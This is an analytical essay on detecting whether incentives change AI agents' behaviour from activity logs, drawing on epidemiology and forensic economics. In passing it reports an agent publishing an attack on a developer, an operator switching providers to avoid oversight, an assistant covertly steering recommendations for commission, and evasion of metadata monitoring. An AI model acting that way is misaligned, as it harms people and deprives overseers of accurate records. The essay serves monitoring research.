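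*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without a comparable group, it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a program. The paper suggests measuring the size of the regression in periods when there was no program. For agents, an analyst could find each agent's busiest day in a month without bonuses and measure how far activity fell the next day.

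### Accounts that last long enough to earn a reward

An agent has to stay active until its reward arrives, so rewarded agents tend to have longer careers even if the reward has no effect. Suppose 50 accounts stop after 2 days and another 50 stop after 20. On day 5, the platform gives a bonus to 25 of the 50 accounts still active, and the bonus has no effect. The accounts with a bonus last 20 days. The other 75 last an average of 8, because they include all the accounts that stopped early. An analyst who divides accounts into "rewarded" and "never rewarded" would conclude that the bonus added 12 days.

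Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* defines immortal time as a period of follow-up in which, by design, the outcome cannot occur. Here, the immortal time is the first five days of every rewarded account. The bias could be severe on Moltbook, where most accounts become inactive within days.

The remedy is to start measuring both groups at the same moment. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* recommends pairing each subject that starts treatment with one that was eligible at that moment but did not start, and giving both the same start date. In the example, this means comparing only accounts that were active on day 5, and both groups would last another 15 days. When rewards arrive on many different dates, the analyst can run a small comparison for each date and combine the results.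 *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* stresses that each comparison should classify subjects only by what was known at its start. An agent without a reward this week can therefore be in the rewarded group next week if it receives a reward then.

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply this approach to AI agents. They followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks and recorded every command. They tested whether agents that open files they don't need ("curiosity") are more likely to later search outside their assigned folder ("probing"). An agent counted as curious only from the command at which it first opened an unneeded file in that task, so later curiosity could not affect how they classified earlier behavior. After adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands so far,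 the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had shown curiosity as for agents that had not (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55).

A study of rewards could likewise record each reward when the agent first sees it and measure time in completed tasks, since some models work faster than others. Even without a reward, the agents opened unneeded files in 32% of their first six tasks but only 19% of the later twelve. A reward that arrived after the sixth task would therefore seem to have made them less curious.

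Bursts remain a problem even when events are recorded in the right order. An agent that is exploring widely may open unneeded files and then leave its folder as part of the same exploration. Jiang and Colditz therefore treat their result as an association and say that a causal interpretation would need further assumptions.

### A protocol for rewards that agents earn

The following steps adapt Iannelli and Ai's protocol to agents and add safeguards against the other errors.

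1. Record when the agent could first have seen the reward. For an agent on a heartbeat, this is the first waking after the reward arrived. If the platform shows only vote totals, download them repeatedly to find out roughly when each vote came in.
2. Using earlier records only, define the moments at which a reward could have arrived. One possible rule is any waking at which the agent had posted in the past day and had not seen a reward in the past six hours.
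3. Plot activity before the reward, and treat a rise at that stage as a warning.
4. Match each reward with several unrewarded moments from the same agent and month. Match on activity over several recent periods, the time since the last action and the number of tasks completed. If an agent has too few such moments, use other agents that were still active and had not yet received the reward.
5. Place inert timestamps at moments that resemble the run-up to a reward, and put them through the same analysis. Repeat this at quiet moments, where any false effect should be much smaller.
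6. Add a known effect to the data, such as two extra posts after each inert timestamp, and check that the analysis finds it. A method that removes every false effect may also remove real ones.
7. Report the share of the apparent effect that the inert timestamps reproduce, with its interval, and state whether each check passed, failed or was inconclusive.

Passing all of these checks would not establish the cause. Iannelli and Ai prove that exactly the same logs can arise whether or not an event causes later activity, so no test on those logs can distinguish the two cases. A platform can get around this by randomizing part of the process. For example, it could show a randomly chosen half of all upvote notifications at the agent's next waking and the other half at the waking after that. The upvotes in both groups would have been earned in the same kinds of bursts, so a difference between the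 groups in activity from the first waking to the second would be an effect of seeing the notification.

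## Operators, model updates and outages as rival explanations

Even if a reward's timing is unrelated to how busy an agent is, something else may change in the same week. The usual rival explanations are operator actions, model updates and outages, which leave somewhat different traces in a log.

| Change | Likely trace |
|---|---|
| The operator shortens the timer | Wakings move closer together, with the same work at each |
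| The operator rewrites the instructions | Any measure may change |
| The provider updates the model | Token counts, message length or speed change for every agent on that model |
| The platform relaxes a rate limit | Intervals stop bunching at the old limit |
| An outage stops some agents | A gap, perhaps followed by a backlog |
| Users assign longer tasks | Duration and tokens per task grow gradually |

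A reward could produce several of the same traces, so the analyst has to find out what else changed.

### The person behind the agent

A change made by the operator is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because operators also read announcements of new incentives. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour but checks a forum only every hour, and posts each time it checks. The forum starts to pay for upvotes, and the agent goes from 24 posts a day to 48. Either the agent or its operator may have changed the forum task in the agent's checklist from every hour to every half hour. The edit would be the same in both cases, so the timestamps of the posts would be the same too.

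On Moltbook, operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, posting rules and engagement habits. *When Agents Talk* notes that some operators may direct their agents precisely while others leave them a lot of latitude. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, who could also post through them directly. Until Moltbook secured its database on 1 February 2026, a stranger could take over an account, so a change in the account's activity might have come from neither the agent nor its owner.

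An unchanged settings file doesn't rule out the owner's influence. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents resembled their own owners in topics, values, emotional tone and style. The resemblance remained among agents with no public bio, which suggests that agents pick it up from everyday conversations and files. But the researchers could not see the owners' private instructions, and some owners may have written their preferences there. If everyday use does shape agents, an owner who keeps talking about a new reward could change an agent's activity without telling it to post more.

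Whether the agent or its operator responded matters for assigning responsibility. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for a widely used Python library. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh also asked for statistics on its activity by time of day as a clue to how it was operating, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Those statistics might have shown that the agent was active when a person would be, but not whose idea the attack was. According to a follow-up post stored on Longterm Wiki, the operator later came forward anonymously and described switching between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. In any one provider's log, the agent would have seemed to stop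 and start with each switch.

The distinction also affects predictions about other agents. If the agent itself responded to the reward, other agents on the same model may well do the same. If its operator responded, agents whose operators missed the announcement will probably not change.

Spotting manufactured activity doesn't require knowing whether a person or a model made the decisions. The x402 wallets that paid themselves created no real trade in either case. A platform that only wants to know whether its reward increases posting doesn't need the distinction either. Assigning rewards by lottery measures the combined response of agents and operators. To measure the agents' response alone, an experimenter would have to keep the operators from changing anything.

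### Updates to the model

A provider can change a model without the operator doing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. In either case, the name in the log may stay the same.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers. Each time, they requested a single token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens, then looked for sudden shifts in those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None were at OpenAI, and two providers they contacted declined to give details. At that rate, a given service has about a 1.6% chance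 of changing in the week a reward starts. If a forum's agents use 20 services that change independently, the chance that at least one changes that week is about 28%. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it doesn't measure effects on the length or speed of responses.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The study measured comment length, although the prompts allowed only 100 characters per comment. Three services changed during the month.

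| Service | What changed | Comment length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | It reported a later knowledge cutoff on six days | 16% longer |
| Mistral | The company moved the account to a new interface | Three to four times as long |
| Claude Opus 5 | It gave more neutral ratings on five days, for unknown reasons | Unchanged |

An observer who saw only message sizes could have mistaken the Mistral change for a strong response to a reward, and would have missed the Opus change.

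A new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can raise token counts even when the text stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 came with one in April 2026, and Anthropic said the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, studied users who switched from Opus 4.6 on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Their token counts rose 32% to 45% relative to a fixed count based on characters. By the fixed count, the median reply became 62% shorter for prompts under 2,000 tokens but 13% to 30% longer for prompts over 10,000, although users may also have changed what they asked. Message sizes in bytes would have shown the change in reply length without the tokenizer's effect.

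Several updates can also arrive together. On the day Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got the new tokenizer, a higher default effort setting that made the model think longer, and an instruction to keep most final replies under 100 words. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later because it harmed coding, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The first two changes raised token counts and the third lowered them, so token counts alone would have been nearly useless for measuring the effect of a reward that began that day.

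Response time is a weaker clue. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists prompt length, reply length, queues, the provider's batching of requests and network delay as influences on it. In a five-day test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was faster at the weekend, presumably because demand was lower. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) treats unusually variable response times as supporting evidence, not proof, that a gateway is switching models.

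Speed can also change the number of actions an agent completes, even if its choices stay the same. An agent that works through a queue without pausing completes 300 actions an hour if each takes 12 seconds, and 360 if a faster model cuts that to 10 seconds.

### Rate limits, outages and longer tasks

Luo and colleagues report that in its first week, Moltbook nominally limited agents to one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Suppose an agent under such a limit tries to post 60 times a day. If the forum drops the limit on the day it introduces a reward, the agent's posts rise by 25% even if the reward has no effect. Before that day, many of the gaps between its posts would have been just over 30 minutes, which suggests that the limit was holding it back.

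Model providers change their limits as well. Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, because OpenAI had started requiring a limit of at least 16 tokens. Platforms can also act against particular accounts. Li reports that after Moltbook intervened, the share of comments from the four most prolific accounts fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. An observer who didn't know about the intervention could have mistaken this drop for a response to the end of a reward.

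An outage just before a reward lowers the baseline. If an agent that normally takes 40 actions a day loses two days of a week to an outage, it averages 28.6 a day for that week, and its return to normal looks like a 40% rise. A comparison group corrects for this only if it was offline for as long. It may not have been, because an outage at one model provider stops only the agents that use that provider, and accounts came back at different times after the Moltbook shutdown. It is simpler to exclude the outage days and any backlog after them from both groups' records.

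Users may also give an agent longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each Claude Code turn until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved, but it could not separate these influences.

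The smooth growth is weak evidence about the models' role. The published curve is a seven-day average, which spreads a sudden jump over a week, and users don't all adopt a new model on its release day. The mix of users was also changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

The longest turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months, or about 20% a month. An analyst who didn't allow for this trend would conclude after a month that a reward with no effect had made the longest turns about 20% longer.

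### Version records and control outcomes

Many rival causes leave a record outside the activity log. The analyst can collect model names, agent versions, timer settings, the platform's rule changes and providers' outage notices. An operator who wants to keep an agent's instructions private can share a hash of them, a short code calculated from the text. Editing even one character changes the hash, so an auditor could see whether the instructions changed in the week of the reward without reading them.

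Update records can be enough to explain a change in behavior. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found an abrupt shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October 2024, when OpenAI replaced one version with another, and no such shift in other models that day. But it also found abrupt shifts that no known update explained, so a change log that lists no update doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

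Another check uses a negative-control outcome, which a rival cause would affect but the reward should not. Suppose a forum pays for posts, and the rewarded agents also summarize their operators' email. If a model update made the agents wordier, their summaries should get longer along with their posts. If only the posts get longer, the update is a less likely explanation. The number of summaries would be a poor control, because it depends on how much mail arrives, which an update wouldn't change. The reward can also affect a control indirectly, for example if an agent neglects email to post.

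*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) used a control of this kind with a method for detecting shifts in groups of agents. The method uses the agents' answers to questions, so it needs more than metadata. Bridgeford and Helm simulated 99 members of the US Congress, giving each agent the same language model and one member's tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, they asked every agent the same questions, converted the answers into numbers, and measured how much each agent's answers had changed since the previous date.

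For questions about public health, the largest shifts clustered in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic (p = 0.014). Questions about candy and chocolate, which the pandemic should not have affected, showed no such pattern (p = 0.956). Questions about general politics fell in between (p = 0.11). With only 13 intervals between dates, the results are too imprecise to show that politics and public health differed.

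The language model stayed the same throughout, so a model update cannot explain these shifts. In general, though, the method does not distinguish between changes caused by the model, its data, its tools or its environment. Bridgeford and Helm write that finding the cause "requires controlled experiments or additional domain knowledge". Activity metadata contains less information than the answers they used, so any method based on it also needs such experiments or knowledge to find the cause.

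### A model update and a reward in the same week

Suppose a forum starts paying some of its agents in the same week that a provider updates the model they run on. The analyst can compare the paid agents with two unpaid groups, one on the same model and one on a different model.

| Group | Posts per day | Tokens per post | Bytes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, updated model | 40 → 54 | 300 → 420 | 1,400 → 1,400 |
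| Unrewarded, updated model | 40 → 44 | 300 → 420 | 1,400 → 1,400 |
| Unrewarded, other model | 40 → 40 | 300 → 300 | 1,400 → 1,400 |

The rewarded agents' output rose by 89%, from 12,000 tokens a day to 22,680, but this total alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reward. Tokens per post rose just as much without the reward, while the posts stayed the same size in bytes, so the update probably included a new tokenizer. The number of posts rose by 14 a day with the reward and by 4 without it, which leaves 10 as the effect of the reward. The agents on the other model didn't change, so the remaining 4 probably came from the update and not from a busier forum.

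The 10 extra posts are the reward's effect on agents running the updated model, and the old model might have responded differently. They include any posts that resulted from operators reacting to the reward.

The groups have to use the same service, not just a model with the same name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a pseudoscientific claim in October 2025 and again two weeks later. The average score rose from 33 to 71 on the website, with no documented version change, but stayed at 24.8 through the API.

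When the outcome is a vote, a comparison group can also remove the effect of changes in voters that apply to all agents. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied blind votes on pairs of chatbot answers from models that never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, voters became steadily more likely to reject both answers, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. The increase fell to 0.19 points a month after the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in votes on other models.

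### Withdrawing the reward

If a reward caused a rise in activity, activity may fall again when the platform withdraws the reward. A model update that arrived at the same time as the reward would normally still be in place after that day.

Vasilyev's record of Claude Sonnet 5 shows why a reversal is persuasive evidence, although this case involved no reward. Sonnet reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual on days 6 to 9, its usual one on day 10, and the later one again on days 11 and 12. Its comments also returned to their usual length on day 10 and became longer again on day 11. A gradual trend would not have vanished for one day, so Vasilyev reasonably infers that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

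If a platform pays in five of ten weeks, chosen at random, there are 252 possible schedules. If the five paid weeks are also the five busiest, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

A reward may have affected an agent's activity even if that activity stays high after the reward ends. The agent may have saved a note to post more often, the operator may have left a faster timer in place, or agents may still be copying one another. A fall in activity is also ambiguous, because the operator may have switched the agent off when the money stopped.

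## Patterns that only the reward would produce

A forum that pays $1 for every day with at least 20 posts gives agents a reason to reach 20 and none to go further. Operators, model updates and outages can all make an agent busier, but few of them would make it stop at exactly 20 posts a day. An analyst can predict this pattern from the rules before looking at the data, then check that it appears only where the reward applies. Economists who look for hidden misconduct in this way call their work forensic economics.

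A precise prediction can reveal a response that total activity would hide. Suppose a 1,000-day log of agent activity from before the reward has 60 days at each count from 17 to 20 posts. A log of the same length from after the reward has only 10 days at each count from 17 to 19, but 210 days at 20. The 150 extra days at 20 match the 150 missing just below it. The average rises by only 0.3 posts a day, which ordinary variation could easily hide, but the increase in days with exactly 20 posts is clear.

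A daily limit of 20 posts would also cause a pile at 20, but then no agent would post 21 times. An operator's standing instruction to post 20 times a day could also cause one. The analyst should check that the pile appeared when the payment began and that unpaid actions, such as comments, show nothing similar. Even then, the pattern doesn't show whether the agent or its operator responded to the payment.

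Other rules lead to other predictions.

| Reward rule | Expected pattern | Where it should be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each post over 500 characters | Many posts just over 500 characters, few just under | Unpaid communities |
| Bonus for tasks finished by midnight on Sunday | A rush on Sunday evening, a lull on Monday | Weeks without a bonus |
| Daily pool of money, shared in proportion to trading volume | Trading with oneself when the share is worth more than the fees | Marketplaces without a pool |

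### Backdated stock options

A stock option lets an executive buy company shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so a lower price that day makes the option worth more. Suppose a share falls from $50 to $40 and is back at $50 by the end of the month. If the company then backdates the grant to the day the price was $40, the executive immediately gains $10 a share. If companies choose dates in hindsight, share prices should fall before the recorded dates and rise after them.

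Lie found this pattern in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), which covered 5,977 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. The pattern was much clearer for unscheduled grants than for scheduled ones, whose dates companies fix in advance. The stock market as a whole also tended to do badly before the grants and well afterward. Granting options just before good news could explain the pattern in a company's own stock, but not in the whole market, because inside knowledge of one company doesn't help an executive predict the market.

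A rule that took effect on 29 August 2002 allowed a stronger test by requiring companies to report grants within two business days. Before then, they could often report them weeks or months late. *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern Around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2007) found that the pattern became much weaker after the rule took effect. It disappeared for grants that companies reported within a day, but persisted for those they reported later and tended to grow with the delay. Backdating would explain why the delay mattered, since a company can backdate a grant only before reporting it, but well-timed news would not.

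In a later study, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), Heron and Lie estimated that companies had manipulated 23% of unscheduled grants priced at market before the rule and 10% afterward. Where operators report their agents' activity themselves, an analyst could run a similar test by checking whether conveniently timed entries are more common in late reports.

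### Impossible working hours

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays doctors a set fee for each type of service. In 2012, a doctor could bill an office visit with a new patient under one of five codes, ranging from $31.09 for 10 minutes to $145.81 for 60 minutes. A doctor who overstates the length of many visits, or bills for visits that never took place, will eventually claim more time than anyone could have worked.

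Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, tested for this by multiplying the time each service takes by the number of times each doctor billed it. They tried to err toward underestimating hours, for example by using the lowest of several time estimates and assuming that doctors worked 51 weeks a year. They also counted only services to patients in Medicare's fee-for-service program, which on average make up less than a third of a doctor's work.

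The claims implied more than 100 hours a week for 2,292 doctors in 2012 and 2,120 in 2013, or about 2.6% of those with at least 20 hours. They implied more than the 168 hours in a week for 615 doctors in 2012 and 530 in 2013.

Fang and Gong also checked whether the flagged doctors favored more expensive codes where these paid best. In a later version with corrected data, they found that flagged doctors favored middle-level codes more than other doctors did when moving up a level brought an above-average gain, and less when the gain was small. Flagged doctors did not favor the highest-level codes significantly more than other doctors did, even where the gain was large.

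The study's method of flagging doctors may explain part of this contrast. The gain is measured in work units that mostly reflect time, so moving up to a code with a large gain usually adds many hours too. Flagging the doctors with the most implied hours therefore favors those who bill such codes, whatever their motive. A fairer test would flag doctors based on one set of services and examine their choices on another.

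In 2020, Matsumoto's comment on *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked* identified coding errors and showed that one source of supposedly measured times contained no measurements. More seriously, the public data overstated how many services some doctors had performed. The code for cataract surgery covers the operation and 90 days of follow-up care. Some doctors who provided only the follow-up entered the number of days in the field for the number of services. When they entered 90 days, the method counted 90 operations, about 450 times the work that Medicare's scale assigns to the follow-up.

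This error probably explains why optometrists, who often provide such care, made up over 20% of the flagged doctors but less than 2% of all doctors. Matsumoto recalculated the hours from detailed claims for a random 5% of patients, using corrected times and counts. Among the doctors the original study flagged, the number above 100 hours fell by 55%. Across all doctors, the number above 168 hours fell from 748 to 150.

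In their reply, Fang and Gong (2020) accept that they made errors and that the public data can overcount services, but consider Matsumoto's estimate of the overcounting noisy and biased. Correcting only the time estimates reduced the number of flagged doctors by about 20%, to 1,845 in 2012 and 1,683 in 2013, and left their main conclusions unchanged. They also note that a regulator with complete claims would not depend on the public data.

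The same mistake could happen with agents if one operator's software records the number of tasks in a field that another operator's software uses for the number of steps. The method also needs a limit that nobody can exceed. A doctor can't see patients in two places at once, but an operator can run a hundred copies of an agent, so 30 hours of work in a day is suspicious only if the log shows that a single copy did it one task at a time.

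### When trading with yourself pays

LooksRare is a marketplace for NFTs, which are unique blockchain records that usually represent digital pictures. It opened on 10 January 2022 and gave its traders free tokens called LOOKS. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2023) reports that each day's tokens were divided among traders in proportion to their trading volume that day. This rule encourages wash trading, which means trading with oneself or with partners to inflate volume. Two accounts with the same owner can sell an NFT back and forth and lose only the fees.

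An analyst can calculate when this is profitable. Let C be the dollar value of the tokens the marketplace gives out in a day, v the wash trader's volume, B everyone else's volume and f the fee as a share of the price. Ignoring the small cost of recording each trade on the blockchain,

profit = C × v/(v + B) − f × v

Wash trading is profitable while total volume, v + B, is less than C/f. LooksRare's fee was 2%, so if the day's tokens were worth $1 million, wash trading would pay until total volume reached $50 million.

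Suppose honest traders trade $2 million. A single wash trader profits most by adding $8 million, which earns 80% of the tokens ($800,000) for $160,000 in fees. But the remaining profit attracts competitors, who can keep adding trades until total volume approaches $50 million, 96% of it fake.

Real trades fit this calculation. In one case that La Morgia and colleagues describe, two accounts sold the same NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour, for a total of about $19 million. They paid about $387,000 in fees and collected tokens worth $1.49 million, for a profit of $1.1 million. For each dollar of volume, they received 7.7 cents in tokens and paid 2 cents in fees. Of the 457 wash trading operations on LooksRare whose participants claimed tokens, 365 were profitable. When wash traders on other marketplaces tried to resell an NFT at a higher price, only about half made money after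 fees.

The timing fits too. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 285 popular NFT collections and found that wash trading peaked on 11 January 2022, one day after LooksRare opened. In the collection with the most wash trades that day, nearly 93% of transactions took place on LooksRare.

The amounts are much less certain. La Morgia and colleagues estimate $3.4 billion of wash trading up to 18 January 2022, including 85% of LooksRare's volume. Chen, Chen and colleagues find only $8.9 million, although their data run until June 2022 and include the collection La Morgia and colleagues found most affected. Differences in data and detection rules can therefore change the estimate by a factor of several hundred.

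Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets*, compared marketplaces with and without trading rewards.

| Marketplace | Trading rewards | Wash trades, share of transactions | Wash trades, share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooksRare | Yes | 22.1% | 94.5% |
| X2Y2 | Yes | 20.6% | 84.2% |
| Blur | No | 9.0% | 29.9% |
| OpenSea | No | 0.5% | 25.1% |

The reward explanation predicts this contrast, but the volume figure for OpenSea is unreliable. The study gives OpenSea's total volume as 37 billion ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which is hundreds of times the amount that exists. La Morgia and colleagues, who covered an earlier period, put the wash-traded share of OpenSea's volume at 0.49%. Blur is also a flawed comparison because it gave free tokens to active users during the study period.

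LooksRare also reduced its rewards in stages. Niu and colleagues found that wash trading's share of its volume stayed above 92% from January to April 2022 and began to fall after a large cut in May. Over the year to January 2023, the share fell from a peak of 98.2% to 69.5%. If wash traders compete freely, the formula gives a fake share of 1 − fB/C, so a fall that large would require the day's tokens to lose about 94% of their value relative to honest trading. Niu and colleagues do not report token prices, but an analyst who had them could test for a drop of that size, which would be stricter than checking that rewards and the wash-trading share both fell.

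Another collection, OG:Crystal, rewarded trades by changing a picture's appearance each time someone bought it, until the picture had gone through seven generations or two months had passed since its first sale. Chen, Chen and colleagues counted 9,412 wash trading events in this collection, far more than in any other, and in 95.7% of cases there was no wash trading after the picture had reached its final form. Interest might have faded after two months anyway, so pictures that reached the seventh generation early would be the most informative cases.

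### Wash trading on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines a period when Polymarket charged no trading fees. Without fees, any reward for volume would make wash trading worthwhile at almost any scale.

Sirolly and colleagues first scored each wallet by how often it closed its positions by selling what it had bought instead of waiting for the outcome. A high score alone is weak evidence of wash trading, because professional traders who offer to buy and sell all day also close their positions often. The method therefore repeatedly averages each wallet's starting score with the scores of the wallets it trades with. This lowers the score of a professional who trades with the public, while wallets that rapidly open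 and close positions with one another keep high scores. The method counts trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades. It doesn't require the trades to form a closed loop, so it can detect chains that an outsider has interrupted.

By this measure, wash trading made up nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 and involved 14% of its wallets. Its share of volume began to rise in July 2024, peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. There is no list of confirmed wash trades to check these estimates against, but one group of 200 wallets whose names began with "MAY" traded over 116 million shares, almost entirely with one another, and lost $57.86 in total.

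Traders may have inflated their volume in the hope of a larger share of an expected airdrop, or giveaway, of a token that Polymarket had not yet issued. Sirolly said that peaks in wash trading were more likely to coincide with rumors about the token, while peaks in genuine trading followed news about the events being bet on (Beyoud, 2025, *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds*).

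This evidence for the motive is much weaker than the evidence about LooksRare. Polymarket had published no formula for distributing the token, so nobody could calculate how much volume was worth manufacturing. Rumors also rarely have an exact date, which makes chance matches with changes in volume likely. Polymarket's home page ranked contracts by their volume over the previous 24 hours, so some wash traders may have wanted to draw attention to a contract rather than earn tokens.

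A preference for very cheap contracts could help to identify the motive. A dollar buys 1,000 shares at a tenth of a cent each but only two at 50 cents, so traders who expected a reward for the number of shares should prefer very cheap contracts, while those who expected a reward for dollar volume would have no such reason. Sirolly and colleagues found a large rise in the fraction of resale volume at prices under one cent. However, the first sharp increase came when trading began on the 2024 presidential election, which had many long-shot candidates, so honest betting may explain part of the rise.

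### Six signs that work less well for agents

Investigators of wash trading and fake accounts have developed warning signs. Ling and colleagues sort them into six groups and explain why several stop being useful when the customers are AI agents. The table adds a possible innocent explanation for each sign.

| Sign of manufactured payments | Possible innocent explanation for AI agents |
|---|---|
| One party controls both sides, or one wallet funds all the accounts | A company pays for all its agents from one account |
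| Payments form closed loops that leave every balance unchanged | None in an ordinary purchase |
| The same money circulates without buying anything | None in an ordinary purchase |
| Amounts are identical or round | A service charges a fixed price per request |
| Accounts start together and act at regular intervals | An operator launches many agents on the same timer |
| Accounts use one venue and rarely deal with outsiders | The agents need only one supplier |

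Most of these signs work by distinguishing a program from a human customer. A person who made 10,000 payments of exactly $0.001, one every minute, would look suspicious, but an agent that checks a price feed every minute would have a good reason to do the same.

Ling and colleagues trained models on human judgments of which payers looked manufactured, using only the payers' behavior. The models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 payers whose payments went outside any identified cluster. They warn that the people who made the judgments may have had a stereotype of fake activity, which the models would then have learned. The result therefore can't show how many of those payers were genuine.

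Where the money goes after the seller receives it is a more reliable sign. Suppose a company gives 100 agents $10 each, and they spend it all on data at $0.001 per request, making a million payments. If the purchases are genuine, the seller keeps the $1,000 or spends it elsewhere. If the company also owns the seller and only wants a high payment count, it can send the $1,000 back to the account that funded the agents and start again. The payments can have exactly the same times and amounts in both cases. Only the later transfer is different, and a seller has no reason to make that transfer after an ordinary purchase.

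Ling and colleagues measure how much activity stays within a cluster of linked wallets by dividing its total number of payments by the number that reach someone outside. A group of agents that buys only from independent sellers scores 1. One x402 cluster made about 29.5 million payments, of which 272,779 went to outsiders, for a score of about 108. Another scored about 7,800, and its central wallet got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

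This test requires knowing who received each payment and where the money went next, so an observer with only timestamps and amounts can't use it. It also has exceptions, because a platform that manages wallets for many customers may move money internally to record real services. Circulating money can show that payments aren't independent purchases, but not which reward, if any, motivated them.

### A switch to a new model within a day

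In one reported case, the release of a better product appeared to act as the incentive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

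A company that wants to copy the best available model would probably switch to a new one quickly. Ordinary business customers have a reason to wait, and usually test a new model first, because it may break a product that already works. An observer could detect the switch from timestamps and model names alone, even if the total number of requests stayed the same.

This is the company's own description of its competitors, and it includes no data outsiders could use to check the claim. It also doesn't include how quickly other large customers switched. Some developers set their software to use the latest model automatically, and enthusiasts try new releases on the first day, so we would need a comparison with accounts of similar size to tell how unusual the switch was.

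Anthropic also used more than activity metadata. It linked the campaign to MiniMax through details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. It also examined what the accounts asked for, and describes repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, such as coding and using software tools, as a hallmark of distillation. The switch could have supported a suspicion of distillation, but a company comparing models for its own product might also have moved half its traffic that day.

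## Evasion and changes that leave no trace

An observer of activity metadata can miss an incentive shift for two reasons. The agent or its operator may deliberately keep activity close to the old pattern, or the new objective may change what the agent does without changing when, how often or how much it acts. A longer record makes deliberate hiding harder, but it doesn't help detect a change that has no effect on the metadata.

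### Changes in content at a constant rate

Suppose a shopping assistant answers 200 questions a day about headphones and recommends one brand in 30% of its answers. The manufacturer starts paying a commission, and the share rises to 70%. The assistant still writes 200 answers of the same length at the same times of day, so its activity log looks the same as before. If the assistant also places the orders, the change might appear in a payment log that names the recipients, because more money would go to that manufacturer.

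Feng and colleagues measured whether agents on Moltbook moved away from their stated personas, which are short self-descriptions, after their most upvoted post. They used a language model to convert each agent's persona and posts into lists of numbers, then compared how similar the two were before and after that post. Of 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, 71.0% moved away from their persona, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. An observer with only a metadata log could not have measured this change, because the log has no field for it.

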